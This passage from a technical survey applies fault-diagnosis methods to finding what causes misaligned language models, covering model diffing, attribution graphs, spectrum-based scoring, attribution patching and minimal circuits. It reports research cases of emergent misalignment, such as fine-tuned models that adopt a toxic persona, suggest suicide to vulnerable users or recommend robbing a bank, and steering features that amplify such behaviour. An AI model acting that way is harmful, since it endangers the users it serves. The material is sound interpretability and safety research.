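In emergent misalignment, the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the specification, because the researchers still have it. Comparing the internals of two models is called model diffing. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pre-training (the first phase of training, on general text). They ran the original and fine-tuned models on their test prompts and ranked the autoencoder's features by the increase in mean activation, averaged over nine models fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers.

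Steering tests then narrowed the top of this ranking to ten features, using strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues refer to features by their rank, which makes it easy to see that the features that changed most are not necessarily the causes. The toxic persona is feature 10, and the others include sarcastic advice (89), satire (31), descriptions of "what not to do" (340) and first-person narrative (573). None of the nine features that increased the most is among the ten.

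Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many personas during pre-training, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious persona because that persona makes the bad advice more probable, and the persona's other behavior then appears too. This fits their reinforcement learning experiments, in which they rewarded versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Broad misalignment still appeared, although the training used only a score and no examples to imitate. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

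If the account is right, the part responsible was already in the "normal" model. Nadaf's extraction of persona directions from an ordinary instruction-tuned model also suggests this. Model diffing finds a part whose use has changed, which helps someone who wants to reverse the change but is less useful for deciding whether the original model was sound.

The original model can be a flawed reference because it may already misbehave. Wang and colleagues also worked with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which was trained to answer every query and given no safety training. Before any fine-tuning on bad advice, it scored 7% on their misalignment test, partly because it suggested suicide to vulnerable users. If this model were the reference, the comparison would miss any feature that causes those suggestions and is equally active before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on benign human-written data amplified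 the behavior, so a comparison could also wrongly identify that data as its origin.

The opposite error is more common. Any fine-tuning changes a model, so comparing a model trained on bad medical advice with the original mixes the effects of the advice being bad with the effects of training on medical advice at all. Vetter and colleagues therefore compared two fine-tuned versions of the same model, one trained on harmful answers and the other on good answers in the same field. They made this comparison for medicine, law and security in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on harmful answers produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

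Even with this better reference, most of the 200 features that had increased or decreased the most appeared unrelated to alignment. They tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens. The researchers read descriptions of the features, picked 126 plausible ones across the four models, and steered with each. Steering with 25 of them caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, well above the rate fine-tuning had produced.

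How far a feature had shifted did not predict how well it worked. Features drawn at random from the same pool of 200 almost never produced misalignment, so the human reading of the descriptions was doing much of the work. In a circuit, a nonzero residual means that some rule has failed. In model diffing, a nonzero difference means only that the two trainings had different effects, and an investigator needs further evidence before blaming the feature. (How to rank such differences is the subject of the next section.)

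Vetter and colleagues also tried to repair the misaligned models by turning features down. For Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the features that had been best at causing misalignment failed to remove it across all three fields. So a feature that can cause the misbehavior in an aligned model may not be what causes it in the misaligned one. Turning up features that had weakened often worked as well. Strengthening one assistant-related feature in Llama cut misalignment from 23% to under 2% in the medical case.

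The tool used for the comparison can introduce errors. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns a single list of features for two models, with a separate set of directions for each. Barez and colleagues warn that crosscoders can make a feature look new when fine-tuning has only rotated an existing direction. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite failure, in which the crosscoder misses a real change. A crosscoder can use only a few features at a time and is trained to reconstruct activations accurately. Representing a small change from narrow fine-tuning improves the reconstruction very little, so the crosscoder learns common features shared by both models instead.

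Their remedy adds a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference itself:

$$\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \rVert^2$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, $z_\Delta$ is the list of features reserved for differences, and the two matrices hold each model's directions for those features. To make the differences larger, Kassem and colleagues had each model answer 100,000 prompts and then had both models read all the answers. The method found features with a causal effect in all ten of their test models. It did better than the methods based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as a simpler method that averages the differences in activations.

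The two models can also be compared by their outputs alone. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) feed random web text to both models and count which tokens' scores fine-tuning raises most often. A model trained on false facts about baking gives "cake" higher scores even in passages unrelated to cake. On models with deliberately planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one cluster of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings in the artificial training documents, which is a real difference between the models but not a fault. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also compares outputs, and adds statistical tests of each proposed difference. Such methods are good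 for noticing unexpected symptoms but don't locate the component responsible.

All these successes call for some caution. Wang and colleagues call theirs a relatively straightforward case, since they knew the misbehavior in advance and the fine-tuning was brief. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, so they also tested models whose fine-tuning data included up to twice as much ordinary text. A difference between two models is also less useful for locating a fault when the models are less closely related. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which come from different companies. Neither is the normal version of the other, so a difference between them is not by itself a reason to suspect a fault.

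### A replacement model and its attribution graph

The references so far supply values to compare but don't explain what the network's parts do. A replacement model is an attempt to explain this. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, a 2025 method that replaces a transformer's feed-forward blocks with cross-layer transcoders and leaves attention unchanged. These transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders, but they learn to reproduce what a block computes, and one feature can write to several later layers.

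For a given prompt, the method draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which active features influenced which others. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \; v_{\text{in},t}^{\top} \, J_{\ell} \, v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$$

where $z_s$ is how active the source is, $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and attention heads carry that signal to the target, and $v_{\text{in},t}$ is the direction the target responds to. The sum covers the layers to which the source writes before the target reads. An investigator can start at the harmful word and trace back along the largest influences, much as an engineer traces wires back from a bad output.

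The graph is the closest thing a language model has to a wiring diagram with readable labels. However, it describes what the network did on one prompt, including whatever went wrong. If a "toxic persona" feature contributes to the words "rob a bank", the graph will show this as ordinary operation. A person has to read the label and decide that the feature shouldn't be there. In de Kleer and Williams's terms, drawing the graph is theory formation, because when the replacement model's output differs from the network's, the replacement is wrong.

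The replacement model's errors can hide real causes or add false suspects. Its transcoders only approximate the blocks they replace, so a graph may omit part of the mechanism, along with any cause located there. The replacement model might also reach the right word by a route that the network doesn't use, which would make the features on that route false suspects. The method also holds attention patterns fixed while it computes influences. The graph can show that a head carried a harmful signal from an earlier word, but it can't explain why the head attended to that word. A fault in the attention pattern would therefore look like part of the network's fixed structure.

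### A hypothesized algorithm

A researcher can also guess the algorithm that a network has learned, write it as a program, and test whether the network follows it. The program then provides a rule for each step, somewhat like the rules in classical fault diagnosis. Causal abstraction tests the guess with interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, a network that adds three numbers might first add the first two and store the sum in a certain layer. To test this hypothesis, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the activation that supposedly holds $4 + 5$ into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to $9 + 3 = 12$. Causal scrubbing, a related test, swaps activations between inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis and checks whether the network's behavior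 stays the same.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues object that these tests mostly compare outputs, so an algorithm can pass without matching the network's intermediate steps. They propose four axioms, each of which must hold on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. The axioms require a way to translate activations into the algorithm's terms and back.

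- Prefix equivalence: after the first $i$ steps, the network's translated state matches the algorithm's state.
- Component equivalence: given the network's own state before step $i$, the algorithm's version of that step produces the state that the network reaches.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing the network's first $i$ steps with the algorithm's leaves the final answer unchanged.
- Component replaceability: so does replacing step $i$ alone.

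They tried these on a small transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. The formulas had ten clauses, each joining two terms by "or", and up to five variables. The network was right 99.76% of the time. Its first block appeared to parse the formula into clauses. In its second block, 34 neurons appeared to evaluate the formula under particular assignments, and strong activity in any one of them was enough to make the network answer "satisfiable".

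Palumbo and colleagues wrote two descriptions of those neurons. In the simple one, a neuron becomes active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which account for some satisfying assignments making a neuron less active. The error rates below are upper confidence bounds.

| Description of the 34 neurons | Neuron states predicted wrongly | Final answers changed when the description replaces the network's steps |
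|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple description preserves the answers better but predicts what happens inside the network much worse. Anyone who tested only outputs would choose it. If they then used it as the specification, they would find neurons "misbehaving" on almost a third of the formulas, even though the network answers nearly all of those formulas correctly.

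The verdict also depends on how closely the states have to match. Palumbo and colleagues examined a network that adds numbers modulo 113, for which other researchers had worked out an algorithm based on sines and cosines. The algorithm matched perfectly when they counted two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, but it never matched when they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place.

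An algorithm that passes such tests makes classical troubleshooting possible. When the satisfiability network gets a formula wrong, one could check whether the first block parsed a clause incorrectly or the neurons evaluated an assignment incorrectly. But because the researchers derived the algorithm from the network, a mismatch between the two can still mean that the algorithm describes the network incorrectly. A conventional solver can at least compute the right answer independently. No such solver exists for a question about how to make money quickly, and nobody has written down the algorithm that a well-behaved model would follow to answer it.

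## Can good and bad runs be compared to rank suspects?

Programmers often debug code without a specification of what each line should do, but they can still tell whether the final output is right. So they run the program on many tests, record which lines each test executes, and look for lines that failing tests execute more often than passing tests do. This record is called a program spectrum, and the method is called spectrum-based fault localization. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) credits the idea to Collofello and Cousins.

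*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which one line of a fee calculator multiplies the amount by 0.20 instead of 0.10. Two of the program's five tests fail. Both failing tests execute the faulty line and no passing test does, so that line ranks first. The check just before it, for whether the amount exceeds 200, ranks second because one passing test also executes it.

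In classical terms, the lines that a failing test executes form a conflict, since at least one of them must be wrong. Passing tests provide only mild exoneration, lowering the score of each line they execute without clearing it completely.

### Two ways to score a suspect

Tarantula and Ochiai are two common scoring formulas. For a component $c$, let $n_{\text{fail}}$ and $n_{\text{pass}}$ be the numbers of failing and passing runs in which it was active, and let $N_{\text{fail}}$ and $N_{\text{pass}}$ be the total numbers of failing and passing runs. Then

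$$\text{Tarantula}(c) = \frac{n_{\text{fail}}/N_{\text{fail}}}{n_{\text{fail}}/N_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{pass}}/N_{\text{pass}}}, \qquad \text{Ochiai}(c) = \frac{n_{\text{fail}}}{\sqrt{N_{\text{fail}}\,(n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{pass}})}}$$

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 answers from a language model, of which 100 are bad, and counts how often three features were active.

| Feature | Active in failing runs (of 100) | Active in passing runs (of 900) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
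|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in bad runs | 80 | 90 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| In every run | 100 | 900 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Rare, only in bad runs | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Tarantula ranks the rare feature first, and Ochiai ranks it last. Tarantula compares how often the feature was active in failed runs (5%) and in passing runs (0%), so the 95 failures in which it was inactive don't lower its score. Ochiai multiplies the share of failures in which the feature was active by the share of its active runs that failed, then takes the square root. For the feature in the top row, these shares are 0.80 and 80/170, or 0.47, which gives a score of 0.61. The rare feature scores lower because its first share is only 0.05, even though its second is 1.00.

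Either ranking could be better. If the bad answers have several separate causes, the rare feature may be one of them, and Ochiai would rank it low. But rare features can also get a perfect Tarantula score by chance. If each of the 2.1 million features in the GPT-4o study were active in just five random runs out of these 1,000, about 20 would be active only in failing runs.

A feature's Ochiai score also depends on how many passing runs the investigator collects. With 9,000 passing runs instead of 900 and the same rates of activity, the feature in the top row would still score 0.89 on Tarantula, but its Ochiai score would drop to 0.26. With 90,000, its Ochiai score would fall below that of the rare feature. The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) reports that Ochiai locates faults in ordinary software better than Tarantula does.

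### From lines of code to neurons

A transformer runs every head and every neuron on every token, so a record of which parts ran would be the same for good and bad answers. Ordinary programs can have this problem too. *SemLoc* (2026) notes that when the fault is a wrong operator or constant, passing and failing tests often execute the same lines in the same order and differ only in the values they compute. It therefore records which runs violate properties that a language model has proposed for those values. Nobody knows what such a property would be for a neuron, so researchers need some other definition of "active".

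Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) were the first to apply the method to neural networks, in *DeepFault*. They counted a neuron as active when its output exceeded a fixed threshold, then scored every hidden neuron with Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, D\*. They tested the approach on six small image classifiers, three for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and three for photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10).

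Nobody knew which neurons were at fault, so the rankings had to be checked indirectly. The test slightly altered the pixels of correctly classified images to make the suspicious neurons more active. On one digit network, targeting the ten most suspicious neurons cut accuracy to 13% with each formula, compared with 87% for ten random neurons. The results for photographs were less consistent. On the largest network, accuracy was 88% with Ochiai's top ten and 91% with random neurons, and D\* generally did no better than random selection on photographs.

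This experiment shows that altering images can excite the suspect neurons and fool the network, but not that those neurons caused the network's original mistakes. It also doesn't isolate the suspects, because changing an image changes the activity of many neurons at once. Eniser and colleagues found that the altered images often also raised the activity of the neurons ranked just below the suspects.

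Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) objected in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* that scoring each neuron alone misses how faults spread through chains of neurons. Their method first finds the neurons that matter for each decision. It divides the output score among the neurons of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, passes the shares back layer by layer, and keeps a small set of neurons in each layer that together account for over 70% of the score. It then applies the spectrum formulas and links the top suspects in successive layers into a path.

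The path method's reported fault detection rate is 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. This rate is the share of misclassified altered images that activated the suspected path, and a high rate becomes easy to achieve as the list of suspects grows. The digit networks have only 20 to 30 neurons per layer, and with ten suspects every method in the comparison scored above 99.9%. The path method reduced accuracy more than DeepFault on most networks, but it also changed the digit images 1.4 to 2.2 times as much, which may explain part of the difference.

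Hashemifar and colleagues also criticize DeepFault's activation threshold as arbitrary. The choice of threshold can determine whether a neuron looks suspicious. Suppose a neuron outputs about 0.2 in every passing run and about 3 in every failing run. With a threshold of 0, it is active in every run and Tarantula gives it a score of 0.50. With a threshold of 1, it is active only in failing runs and gets the maximum score of 1.00. With a threshold of 4, it is never active and has no score. Hashemifar and colleagues used a threshold of 0, which is natural for their networks because inactive neurons output exactly zero, but that threshold would miss this neuron.

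Sparse autoencoder features are also zero most of the time, but a language model's answer can contain hundreds of tokens. A feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens has a 99% chance of being active at least once in a 500-token answer. If one active token were enough to count the feature as active in that answer, it would look like a feature that is always on.

Later tools for image classifiers and other small networks mostly moved away from counting activity. Arachne ranks individual weights by their gradients and their effect on later layers, and DeepMufl alters parts of a network to see how its performance changes. Spectrum methods have since returned in robotics. Kanwal and colleagues divided the space around a robot arm into small cubes and scored each cube by how often the arm passed through it on failed attempts to grasp an object. Across 96,000 simulated attempts, the best formulas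 gave a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one about 70% of the time, compared with about 66% for the best existing measure tested. Because each cube is only a region of space, a high score shows where the arm tends to go when something has gone wrong, not what caused the failure.

### A suspect that only recognizes the prompt

A feature can be in the same position as the cube. Suppose the feature active in 80 failing and 90 passing runs just detects questions about money, and the model often answers such questions badly for an unrelated reason. The feature still scores 0.89. But if the investigator looks only at the 170 runs about money, the feature was active in all 80 failures and all 90 successes, so its score falls to 0.50, the same as a feature that is always on.

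Comparing runs on the same topic removes this false suspect, though a feature could still respond to the tone or length of the prompt. The strictest comparison uses several answers to the same prompt, but a transformer's activations on the prompt don't depend on the answer that follows. Every feature active on the prompt is therefore active in every run, good or bad, and Tarantula scores them all at 0.50. The investigator could count activity on the words of the answer instead, but then a feature that detects talk of crime would become active because the model had already written "rob a bank".

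Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona by comparing mean activations, a method that needs no threshold but still compares only how active features are. The survey by Zhang and colleagues recommends such methods only as a "first-pass" filter, since a later layer may cancel a strongly active feature. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also starts with the change in each feature's mean activation on the same 44 prompts, then adds stages to separate features that merely accompany misalignment from those that help cause it.

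In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often a feature that responds to something in the input also affects the output. They took 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google, and found the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most directly promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how far the model's predictions shift toward the list when the experimenters amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

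Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded reliably to the word "primary" (an input score of 0.82), but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it further made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about hair. In general, features in the first half of the network mostly tracked the input, and features in the last third mostly affected the output.

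The objection to ranking by activity is serious. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average number of promoted tokens in a short generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Still, their score is a narrow measure of effect. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, but they may influence the answer through later features without directly promoting any particular word.

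A ranking by activity can also miss features that weakened. Vetter and colleagues found that training on harmful answers suppressed features related to refusal, crisis response and empathetic language. If such a feature were active in 80% of good runs and 10% of bad ones, Tarantula would give it a score of only 0.11, so an investigator has to read the bottom of the list as well as the top.

### Estimating an effect with a gradient

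Activation patching measures a component's effect directly, but every component needs its own run of the network, which is impractical for a list of two million features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a component has activation $a$ in one run and $a + \delta$ in another, and $M$ is a score for the output, the estimated effect of swapping in the second activation is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

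The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the output score changes as the activation changes. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives this rate for every component. Multiplying it by the difference in activation between the runs gives the estimated effect. The estimate is near zero for a feature that has no influence on the score or barely differs between the runs.

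The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant over the whole change, which is often false. For example, let $M = a^2$ and let $a$ go from 1 to 3. The true effect is $9 - 1 = 8$. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the change in $a$ is 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$.

Attribution patching can make large errors on real networks. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways the method fails that cause it to miss important components. Unlike the General Diagnostic Engine, attribution patching can therefore leave the responsible part off the list of suspects.

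Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, downstream of the component. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. In the toy example, the extra term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2 = 2$ per unit of change, or 4 in total, which brings the estimate to exactly 8. A correction that used only the curvature of the neuron itself gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Computing the right term costs about three times as much as a single backward pass, so Zhang and Wang suggest using it only where it is large compared with the original estimate. For big changes, they divide the path from $a$ to $a + \delta$ into several steps. With five steps, this reduced the error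 by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors found to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that many of the errors on any one prompt are in the same direction. They measured 256 neurons per layer, used some of them as a sample to find the typical error, and added that error to the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons. On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

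### One prompt, two answers

In late 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI applied attribution to misaligned answers. They took a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and looked for prompts that sometimes produced an aligned answer and sometimes a misaligned one. They sampled 35 pairs, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt.

For each feature $i$ and prompt token $t$, they estimated how much the feature supported an answer:

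$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the activation at that token, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the answer's loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. A positive value indicates that, by this estimate, mean-ablating the feature would make the answer less likely. They averaged this value over the prompt, then subtracted the good answer's average from the bad answer's.

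Both answers follow the same prompt, so they share the same $a_t$ and differ only in the gradient. If a feature detects health questions and makes both answers more probable to the same degree, its two attributions cancel out. A feature keeps a high score only if its activity favors the bad answer over the good one. This comparison therefore handles the objection about prompts much better than any count of activity could, though only as accurately as the linear estimate allows. It also uses only one model, so the investigator doesn't need a version from before the fine-tuning.

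The method scores activity on the prompt alone, so it can't find a feature that becomes active only after the model starts answering. It also requires a good answer to compare with the bad one, so it can't be used on a prompt that the model always answers badly.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution and tested each by steering. They suppressed it in the misaligned model and amplified it in a separate, aligned model, and GPT-5 graded the answers. They compared these features with the 100 whose activation differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the amount of misalignment, and their average effect was larger. However, the attribution list came from comparing answers and the activation list from comparing models, so weighting by effect may not account for the whole improvement. A second experiment,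 on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, used 148 pairs of answers and gave the same result.

The same feature ranked first in both experiments. It also had the largest effect of all the features tested. Amplifying it in the aligned models increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because amplifying it makes the model write aggressive and inflammatory text. But the web pages that activate it most strongly are long political arguments about policy and government. An investigator who judged the feature only by those pages would probably have labeled it "political commentary" and moved on to the next feature.

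## Can minimal sets of responsible components be computed?

A ranking scores suspect components one at a time, but a harmful answer may depend on several components working together. Classical diagnosis returns sets of components, each just large enough to account for the symptoms. The closest activity in interpretability research is circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that reproduces a behavior while the experimenter ablates or patches everything outside it. Such a part is called a sufficient circuit.

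### Removing one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats a network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each edge carries one node's output into a later node. The experimenter supplies prompts that show the behavior and matching prompts that don't. ACDC works backward from the output, taking one edge at a time and replacing what it carries with the value from a matching prompt. It deletes the edge permanently if

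$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full network, $H$ is whatever remains of it so far and $e$ is the edge. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and the experimenter chooses the threshold $\tau$.

One test used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model assigns higher probability to two-digit numbers above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges for this task, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

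The result depends heavily on the experimenter's choices. Conmy and colleagues report that performance varied with the metric, the threshold and the replacement values, and in one case with the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behavior. On one task, it recovered them only when the threshold was very small. This is a serious gap when searching for the source of harmful answers, because the cause may be a weakened component that normally suppresses them.

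The threshold also limits only the damage from each deletion. A thousand deletions that each do slightly less than $\tau$ of damage can together do almost $1{,}000\,\tau$, so the final circuit may be much less accurate than one would expect from the threshold. And because ACDC never rechecks an edge it has kept, the final circuit may include edges that later deletions have made unnecessary.

### Four grades of minimality

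*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) specifies what a search like this can guarantee. It separates the search from the test that a circuit must pass, a faithfulness predicate $\Phi(C, G)$ that is true if circuit $C$ matches network $G$ closely enough by the investigator's chosen standard. For example, the standard could require the total KL divergence to stay below a limit.

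Their example is a network of six components with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network combines its components by XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

Identical components cancel in pairs, so the whole network outputs $x_2$. A circuit passes the test only if it also outputs $x_2$ for all four possible inputs.

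| Grade | What must be true of a circuit that passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit passes | $\{v_1\}$ |

(Hadad and colleagues illustrate the weakest grade with $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, but that set is also locally minimal, so the whole network is a clearer example.)

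A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary components. For example, removing any one member of $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ may change the output, while removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not, because they only cancel each other. Reiter's diagnoses meet a stronger condition, subset-minimality, which means that no proper subset of a diagnosis is also a diagnosis.

A greedy search in the style of ACDC does badly on this network. Working from $v_6$ down to $v_1$, it removes $v_6$, but removing any other single component then breaks the circuit, so it returns five components when one would be enough. Further passes don't help, although Hadad and colleagues prove that searching until no single component can be removed always produces a locally minimal circuit. The same problem arises in ordinary neural networks. Their example is a network that computes $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)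 + x$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Removing either of the first two terms changes the output, but removing both leaves it the same.

These guarantees also require different numbers of tests. For $n$ components, one greedy pass takes $n$ tests, and repeated passes can take about $n^2/2$. A binary search needs only about $\log_2 n$, or 15 tests for 32,000 edges. It removes the first half of the components in a fixed order, checks the result, and then removes more or fewer. It stops when it finds a point in the order where removing one more component breaks the circuit, which guarantees only quasi-minimality. On the XOR network, though, it happens to do better than the greedy search. Starting from $v_6$, it reaches $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ in two tests because it removes $v_4$, $v_5$ and $v_6$ as a group.

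### When adding a component can break a circuit

The greedy search fails here because the test isn't monotonic. A test is monotonic if adding more of the network's components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. In the XOR network, $\{v_1\}$ passes but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails.

Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it returned a circuit $C$ that contained a smaller passing circuit $C'$, and let $c$ be a component in $C$ but not in $C'$. The search kept $c$ because the remaining components failed the test when it tried removing $c$. But those components included all of $C'$, so by monotonicity they must have passed, which is a contradiction.

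They also give conditions that make a test monotonic. The test must require the circuit to match the network on every input in some region, for all values of the removed components that some input in an equally large or larger region could produce. Restoring a component then can't cause a failure, because its normal value is one the test already covers. The argument also requires that every mixture of activations from different inputs be one that a single input could produce. This condition is demanding because the early activations in a network with several layers largely determine the later ones, so most mixtures of activations from two inputs don't correspond to any third input. Tests based on zero or mean ablation aren't guaranteed to be monotonic.

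### Circuits and blocking sets

A blocking set is a set of components whose alteration stops every sufficient circuit from working. For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever either head A is intact or heads B and C are both intact. The minimal sufficient circuits are {A} and {B, C}. Stopping the answer requires altering A and at least one of B and C, so the minimal blocking sets are {A, B} and {A, C}.

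Hadad and colleagues prove that, for a monotonic test, the blocking sets and the sufficient circuits determine each other. The smallest set that hits every blocking set is a smallest sufficient circuit, and the smallest set that hits every sufficient circuit is a smallest blocking set. In the example, {A} hits both blocking sets and is the smallest sufficient circuit.

They turn this into an algorithm. It removes each component from the full network, then each pair, then each group of three, and records the blocking sets, which are the groups whose removal makes the network fail the test. It then computes the smallest hitting set of the recorded blocking sets. If this hitting set passes the test, no smaller circuit exists. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because hitting some of the blocking sets never takes more components than hitting all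 of them.

This closely resembles Reiter's theorem that diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. Hadad and colleagues don't connect their result to fault diagnosis, but one can derive a correspondence in four steps:

1. Let the behavior be the misbehavior, such as the answer about robbing a bank. A circuit now passes the test if it still gives that answer. Where Reiter has "working", read "intact".
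2. If a set of components is sufficient and the test is monotonic, the misbehavior continues no matter which other components stay intact. For the model to behave well, the members of that set therefore can't all stay intact. A conflict has the same form, since its members can't all be working.
3. A repair alters some set $\Delta$ and leaves the rest intact. The misbehavior survives exactly when the rest contains a sufficient circuit, which means that $\Delta$ has missed one.
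4. A repair therefore works exactly when $\Delta$ hits every sufficient circuit, just as a candidate must hit every conflict. Minimal blocking sets play the part of minimal candidates.

The main advantage of this version is that it needs no rule for what each head should do. The investigator only has to recognize the bad answer, which a judge can do. But the result is less informative than a classical candidate, which is a set of parts that may be broken. A blocking set only shows where an alteration would stop the behavior. For example, ablating every head in a model would stop it from recommending bank robbery, but would also destroy its other abilities. A smaller blocking set can also consist of healthy parts that the model needs for grammar, so an investigator would have to test what else the repair damages.

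The derivation fails without monotonicity. Suppose the XOR network's misbehavior is outputting $x_2$. The minimal sufficient circuits are $\{v_1\}$ and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. The smallest sets that hit all five circuits are $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ and $\{v_1, v_4, v_5\}$. Yet removing $v_2$ alone changes the network's output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which stops the misbehavior while leaving the sufficient circuit $\{v_1\}$ intact. Step 3 is therefore wrong for this network. Removing $v_3$ as well brings the misbehavior back.

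The algorithm for finding the smallest circuit returns the wrong answer on the same network. Removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ breaks the network, so the algorithm records five blocking sets with one member each. Their smallest hitting set contains all five components. This set passes the test, so the algorithm returns it as the smallest possible circuit, although the correct answer is $\{v_1\}$.

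### Certified circuits in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four image networks, with 8 to 72 components each. The components were neurons in the MNIST digit network, while the other three networks used convolutional filters, which detect local patterns. To certify a circuit, they joined a copy of it to the full network and fed both the same input. A program called a verifier then tried to prove that the two outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other for every input in a region around some sample images. They compared this approach with a greedy search that checked only the sample images.

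| Network | Robust circuits, sampled search | Robust circuits, certified search | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 s and 612 s |
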